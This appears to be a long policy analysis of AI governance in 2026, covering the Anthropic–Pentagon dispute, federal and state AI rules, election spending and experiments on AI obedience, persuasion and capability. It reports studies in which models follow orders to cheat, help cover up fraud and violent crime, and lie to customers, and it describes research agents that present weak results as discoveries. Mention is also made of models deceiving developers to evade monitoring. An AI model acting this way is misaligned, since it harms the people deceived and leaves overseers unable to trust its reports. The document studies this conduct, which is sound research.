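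On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies controlled by a hostile state, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

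### The same facts under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". Government lawyers had also backed away from their main argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery.

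On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and decided that it was, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin had discounted that incident. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

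The courts reached conflicting results partly because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case is about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Judge Lin found that he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found that he acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term.

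At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could itself justify treating Claude as a risk. One called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An AI developer can't show an army what its product will do as precisely as a truck maker can, so a feature of the technology helped extend the government's power over its developer. The same reasoning could apply to every AI developer, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

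On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

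### Power over a company and power through it

The dispute is good evidence that the American government hasn't lost its power over AI companies. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company had little power over the department, because it couldn't see how officials used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. This is very different from Cotra's scenario, in which a company overpowers the state.

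If AI risk is mainly an institutional failure, the fault here lies mainly with Congress. It hasn't decided whether agencies may use AI to analyse everyone's purchased data, so the rule had to come from a contract clause instead of a law. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. The objection is reasonable in a democracy, since nobody elected Anthropic, but it assumes that the law already prohibits what it should, which is doubtful for surveillance.

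On the technology reading, the dispute shows that fewer people can refuse to take part when AI does the work. In a surveillance programme that employs thousands of analysts, any of them can object or tell a journalist, whereas a programme that runs on Claude needs the consent of only one company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so he could look for a more willing one, as Nixon looked for a more willing official. By September the department expected to move its classified work off Claude within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

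A government cannot find a more willing supplier if every capable one sets the same conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its military contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Two companies with similar conditions are a better check on the government than one, but not a strong check if neither can see what the government is doing.

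Other parts of the government have continued to use Anthropic's models. On 1 December, vetted public-sector security teams got access to its newest hacking-capable model through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. They counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Officials can punish a supplier without losing much while rivals offer something nearly as good, but they would find it much harder if one company pulled far ahead.

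### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

The federal government once had more formal access to AI developers' safety tests than it has now. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies that trained the largest models to report their test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Nothing about the technology required him to do so, so the government appears to have chosen to give up a power it had.

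In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified test of hacking skill determines which models qualify. Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, but the order includes no criteria for choosing them.

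The president, his party and the agencies were the same before and after Mythos, so this is roughly a case where the technology changed and the institutions didn't. Policy changed a lot for an administration that opposed regulation. This supports the claim that advanced AI creates new demands on governments, but not the claim that governments can't meet them.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump cancelled a signing in May, and his former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly objected to him in person, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. By Carpenter and Moss's test, there is some evidence of capture, because the industry pressed for changes and the final version moved closer to what it wanted. The evidence is incomplete because Trump also said he was worried about losing ground to China, and nobody has shown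 that 90 days would have served the public better. The order also assigned work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both of which had lost staff in the 2025 cuts.

The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system that grew out of it de facto licensing. The administration hadn't published the detailed framework by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company could decline to take part, but it would have seen what happened to Anthropic. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive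 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

Informal pressure of this kind suggests that the state has considerable power over companies but is itself subject to weak oversight. If an agency formally refuses a licence, the company can ask a court to review the decision, and legislators can ask the agency to explain it. Neither is easy when the company has technically acted voluntarily.

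### Promises, a task force and an inquiry

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Trump called morally binding, though it isn't legally binding. The companies promised internal teams to monitor what their AI can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee those teams. After meeting with officials in early December, they committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

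The companies will hire the auditors themselves, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's own aircraft. The audits may still be useful, since an auditor who had seen OpenAI's alerts in June might have asked why the tests were still running. But an auditor under this accord has no legal power to stop a test, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty except damage to its reputation.

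The government's side of the accord is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton has to plan for AI-enabled threats to the country (Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*) and also keep America ahead in the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of roles, but Congress created it by law, whereas Clayton leads the work on AI at the president's request.

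The Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law, since it can already demand documents from companies and sue those that deceive their customers. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The outcome will be a fair test of whether existing powers are enough, though judging by Facebook's history, it could take years.

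Companies still decide the pace of development. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and safety (fraza.ua's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*). He also asked governments to set rules for very capable systems. He estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that waits alone gives up much of its lead. An American law could make them all wait, but it could not bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that margin. The main obstacle to a short delay is therefore that the US government has not chosen to require one. A delay of a year or more would probably need an agreement with China.

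### Laws with penalties

Binding rules for frontier models have come mainly from the European Union and a few American states. California's and New York's laws mostly require transparency, while the EU's AI Act gives officials more direct control.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents (usually within 15 days), protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
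| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned them from using it in ways that discriminate.

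A duty to report helps only if it covers the right events. California's definition of a critical incident covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers, under certain conditions, models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that much of what its agents did fell outside the law. Legislators wrote the definition in 2025, before any such attack happened, so this gap is another small example of Collingridge's dilemma.

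On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast. A month earlier, OpenAI had told the state's governor that it supported annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls. Companies therefore don't always resist regulation, although agreeing to an audit in principle is a much smaller burden than losing a lawsuit.

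The EU's powers are the strongest of these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But little is publicly known about how the Commission has used these powers, and it has been slow to enforce the Digital Services Act. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

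Supporters of the institutional view would say the EU and the states show that governments can write rules for AI when they want to, and that the delays are political choices. Supporters of the technology view would answer that passing a law doesn't yet give governments control over AI. The Commission needs staff who can test a frontier model as well as its developer can, and it is competing for them with the companies it regulates. Europe also has few frontier developers, so an order to withdraw a model could deprive European companies of the best tools while the developer kept selling them elsewhere.

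### Attempts to override the states

Some AI companies and investors want Congress to replace state laws with a single, lighter federal standard. One argument for this is that a developer can't sensibly train a different frontier model for each of fifty states. But Congress has passed no law that could replace the state laws, so cancelling them now would leave the United States mostly with voluntary promises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and on how much the states need the money.

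The dispute then moved to the congressional elections of November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light federal rules. Public First, which gets part of its money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent over $63 million.

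Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, which is eight times the largest fine for a first violation of that law. Public First spent $15 million on his side. Bores lost in June, but because the better-funded network was backing him, his defeat is not a clear case of an industry punishing a legislator. The attack also lost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested.

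The overall results are hard to interpret because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But if 40 of them had been certain to win anyway, the group could have won as few as one of the eight races in doubt. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The candidate they backed most heavily in November was the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, two groups spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

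Several winning Democrats campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires, and voters in 43 cities approved limits on data centres. Miller and colleagues treat this as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. They also report a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have helped those candidates whatever their views on AI, and nobody yet knows how many votes the issue changed.

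The elections showed that money doesn't reliably buy the result, which counts against the bleakest version of the institutional view. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws, will both sit in the next House of Representatives. But an industry that wants to prevent federal regulation needs far fewer allies than its opponents do. A bill must pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then avoid or survive a presidential veto, and the industry only has to stop it at one of those points. The new Democratic majority in the House can at least demand documents and testimony from AI companies without passing legislation.

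### Whether states will absorb AI

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to take much more control than they have so far. His *Locked Down* argues that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. He thinks they will treat frontier AI the same way, because it depends on a few large data centres, fragile investment and the government's goodwill. In his view, when officials ask what happens if somebody steals a model or removes its safeguards, companies can answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, and intelligence officials and frightened politicians won't accept that.

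Leicht also thinks this control could last, because a government that controlled the best AI could use it to track chips and watch for rival projects, whereas printing presses couldn't be used to stop people from building other presses. He therefore expects control to tighten through small, mostly well-meant steps, in which officials ask to take part in decisions and companies agree.

The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, especially the unpublished review framework and the choice of an intelligence chief to run AI policy. The accord that leaves supervision to the companies fits it less well. Leicht also acknowledges an exception to his history: restrictions on encryption software failed because the software spread too easily. A model that anyone can download is more like encryption software than a tank, so governments may be able to absorb the frontier laboratories while capable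 older models remain outside their control.

If Leicht is right, a company is unlikely to overpower the American state, and the greater danger is that the two will merge. An administration that could punish a developer for refusing surveillance work could also reward one that accepted it. Leicht proposes dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. Davidson and colleagues want similar divisions to prevent coups, but it isn't obvious why a president who already had most of the control would agree to share it.

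Ball opposes a licensing system for AI. Licensing would give officials power over every developer, including those that never sell to the government. Hegseth's department could cut Anthropic off from military business, but it couldn't stop the company from selling Claude to everyone else, as a licensing authority could. Ball also emphasises that the technology's future is uncertain, but licensing requires officials to decide in advance what counts as safe. In 2025 he proposed a voluntary system in which government-approved private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits.

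The Anthropic dispute makes Ball's worry about political misuse more convincing than it was before 2026. It doesn't settle the question, because the administration punished Anthropic without any licensing law and was already influencing releases through an unpublished process. A licensing law with public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might leave officials with less discretion than they had without one. Private certifiers have a different weakness, because they would compete for customers and a developer could choose the most lenient one.

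## Experiments on what AI lets a small group do

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what officials may ask Claude to do. Experiments can directly test what the dispute didn't show, which is how an AI model responds when somebody gives it a bad order. They can also test two other premises of the technology view, that AI persuades better than people and that it lets a few people do the work of many.

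### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

If a ruler's orders can fail because people refuse them, it matters whether AI refuses less often. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). A player sees ten rolls of a die, reports each one, and earns a cent for every dot reported, so someone who reports ten sixes gets 60 cents whatever the die showed. The researchers asked 390 Americans to write instructions for a person and for a chatbot to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people then acted on the instructions and earned a bonus for following them.

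Nearly all the people and AI models followed honest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that when the instructions called for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

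If each person had a 42% chance of obeying, an order that needed five people, deciding independently, to obey would succeed about 1% of the time, compared with 93% for five copies of GPT-4 that reacted alike.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which players earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. The working-paper version of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) also reports that people and GPT-4 were equally likely to ignore the instruction and declare everything, at 35% each. But 39% of people declared part of the income, compared with 4% for GPT-4. In this game, then, people were more likely than GPT-4 to obey only partly, but no more likely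 to refuse outright.

The players in both games were anonymous strangers who risked losing only a small bonus. Whether people refuse orders also depends heavily on the situation. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 people followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. The 42% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many officers would obey an unlawful order, and the contrast between people and machines in the same situation is more informative.

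Delegation also affected the people who gave the orders. In a separate experiment with 597 participants, 95% were honest when they reported dice rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when a machine did the reporting and they set its goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A leader with such a dial could get an unlawful result without giving an unlawful order, which would make it harder for a court to prove intent.

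### What guardrails change

Köbis and colleagues then added guardrails, which in this study were short messages reminding the model not to cheat. Some were general statements about fairness, some were statements that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and the strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

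GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it got. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the strictest message came at the end of the user's request. Placed there, it cut the odds that a model would comply with a request to cheat by about 99% in the dice game and 94% in the tax game. After a 99% cut in the odds, a model that had complied 98% of the time (odds of 49 to 1) would still comply about a third of the time (0.49 to 1).

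The model was the same with and without the message, so the experiment comes close to testing one technology under different rules, and the rules made a large difference. A law could, for instance, require a bank to attach a specific prohibition to every request its staff make to an AI agent. But legislators can't list every unlawful order in advance, and the general reminders worked much less well. Whoever controls the system can also delete the message, so these guardrails restrain a dishonest employee better than a dishonest head of the organisation, who is the person Davidson and colleagues worry about.

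Another weakness of voluntary guardrails is that if only some suppliers train their models to refuse, customers who want to cheat can go to the others. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### Obedience in newer models

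All four models in the delegation study date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models are usually more capable, but they may be more or less likely to obey bad orders, because developers can train a model to refuse. The study doesn't seem to have been repeated directly on newer models, though two studies from 2026 test related behaviour.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a company's profits and then given the chance to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. The other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2) resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost always cheated at dice when asked, so a model that obeys petty dishonest orders may still refuse to hide a violent crime. The researchers refined the scenario on one of Google's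 models until that model covered up the crime, so the scenario may be unusually likely to produce bad behaviour.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in 112 cases where a company would prefer to deny a customer something it owed. To distinguish lies from mistakes, the researchers first used a neutral question to check that the model could correctly state what the customer was due, then gave it a reason to deny the claim. Model families differed substantially in how often they lied without being told to.

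Neither study compared the models with people. But obedience varied widely between models, which suggests that it isn't a fixed property of AI. The differences depend at least partly on how developers train their models, which a government could regulate.

### Persuasion against experts

A leader who can't order people to cooperate may still be able to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

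AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. No group of people came close.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

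The debaters chose the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI still led by about four points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The lead probably disappeared because the AI could no longer make as many factual claims, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

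This finding suggests a rule that institutions could impose. Limiting how much and how quickly an automated account can write on a messaging platform might remove most of AI's advantage over skilled people. But the platform would first have to identify automated accounts, and a campaign could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

In the last experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

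Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and their human persuaders were strangers who could communicate only in writing. A trusted friend or a politician speaking to a crowd might be more persuasive.

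The study used six models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AI already came out ahead with these models, so the stronger ones released since are more likely to widen the gap than to reverse it.

An AI only as persuasive as a person could still reduce the number of people a campaign needs. A canvasser can have about four such conversations an hour, so a million conversations would take about 125 people a full year. With AI, a handful of staff could run them all. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer ones. But they add that even if both sides in an election had the same AI, its supplier could influence the result by deciding which positions the model argues for.

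### A simulated attack on a company

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether AI could attack a simulated company network without human help. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

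The following month the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The jump from 3 to 6 could be luck, but completing the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

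These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could take over small, poorly defended systems, but that it couldn't tell from this test how Mythos would perform against good defences.

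Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of similar tests. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, which makes it harder to dismiss such scores as artificial.

Twenty hours is half a week's work for one expert, so a single success doesn't replace many people. But someone who could afford to run a thousand attacks at once with copies of the AI would get the equivalent of 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of one person's time, and none of the copies could refuse or inform the police unless the developer had trained them to.

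### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment in biology gave a less alarming result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

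The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

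The trial had only nine complete successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase was plausible. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

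Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most capable models. They also excluded much of what a real group would need to do, such as finding materials and setting up a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than a real project. But a real group might include trained scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and they would be better able to notice when an AI's advice is wrong.

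### Research without researchers

Cotra's scenario, in which one company pulls far ahead, depends on AI taking over AI research. AI agents have already beaten human experts on narrow tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on less well-defined work. The team took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

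Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents wrote all the code and ran the experiments without help, but they tested ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aim within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems.

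Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, and its result fits their view that progress will be gradual. But the team also included staff of the AI Security Institute and other outside researchers. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

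The failure is evidence that AI can't yet replace a company's researchers. It is weaker evidence that a few people would still need most of their staff. The agents lacked judgment about which questions to pursue and when to start again, but a few senior researchers could supply it. The agents did the engineering themselves, so a plot to build the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues might also need fewer engineers who could expose it, even while agents remain poor researchers.

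### From a test score to power

A high score on simulated attacks gives an attacker real power only if other steps also succeed. Suppose a model completes 60% of simulated attacks, and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a real company's network and a 25% chance of avoiding its defenders (the last two figures are invented). The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 3%. Someone who needed to break into one particular company would usually fail, but a criminal willing to rob any company, who attacked 100 of them independently, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding against at least one.

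Test scores are therefore a better guide to how much AI helps with misuse than to how much it helps with taking control of a country. A thief who fails can try again elsewhere, but a coup usually has to succeed against particular institutions, often at the first attempt. Turning persuasion into power is also difficult, because an AI that can change people's minds in 14 minutes still has to find millions of people willing to talk to it for that long, and reach them again as the effect fades.

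Institutions control several of these other steps. They can require companies to fix known security flaws, platforms to check who is opening accounts, and laboratories to screen orders for dangerous material. But these measures work best against outsiders. A government that uses AI on its own citizens already has access to their records and the authority to contact them, and it employs many of the people who might otherwise try to stop it.

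Only the laboratory trial measured what people could do with AI's help. The others tested AI alone or AI following somebody's instructions. A more direct test of the technology view would give the same large task to five people with AI agents and to fifty people without them, and include an order that some of them ought to refuse. Researchers could then measure how much work the small team finished and how often anyone stopped the order.

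## What experts and the public judge

No country has yet lived with AI that can replace most of its officials, so policymakers often ask people who study AI what they expect. The answers show which dangers well-informed people worry about, but they are much weaker evidence of how large those dangers are.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest. The panel had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

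For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, within five years. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody adopts new measures against AI risk, then assuming that governments and companies adopt "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

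| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI (systems with goals nobody intended) | about 17% | 9% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | between 5% and 10% |

Dangerous capabilities rank above governance failure, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the ranking seems to favour the technology view only weakly. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states.

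The comparison between the two columns is more useful because it keeps the technology the same and changes what institutions do. It is one of the two tests of the institutional and technology views, conducted here as a thought experiment by the experts. They expected affordable measures to remove a little under half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities and more than half of the risk from competition. They expected a smaller reduction in the risk from power centralisation. Panellists who explained why that risk would persist cited economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other.

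The experts' answers don't show how much risk would remain under strong institutions, because the researchers asked about pragmatic measures, which are cheaper and weaker than the best possible ones. The researchers also described these measures only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary audits and another a licensing law. And they didn't ask about a world with today's institutions and no advanced AI, so the answers can't show whether institutional failure or the technology itself accounts for more of the harm.

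### Who should act

The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators and organisations that set standards) typically scored 4 or 5. Users and other members of the public scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable group.

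The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of how far a group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm, so these scores are not shares of blame. A fire brigade would score highly on the first two for a fire it did not cause. Governments may have scored highly because they can make rules for everyone, or because the experts thought past government neglect had caused the problem, and a single score can't separate these reasons.

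The researchers draw one conclusion that supports the institutional view. Developers bear the cost of precautions while most of the benefit goes to other people, so they have an incentive to take too few and to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups the experts hold most responsible, could therefore fail together.

### Different people rated different risks

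The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. Someone who has spent years studying misaligned AI probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous. If specialists in every field overestimated their own risks equally, the percentages would be too high but the ranking would not change. The ranking could also be wrong if some fields attract more worried people than others.

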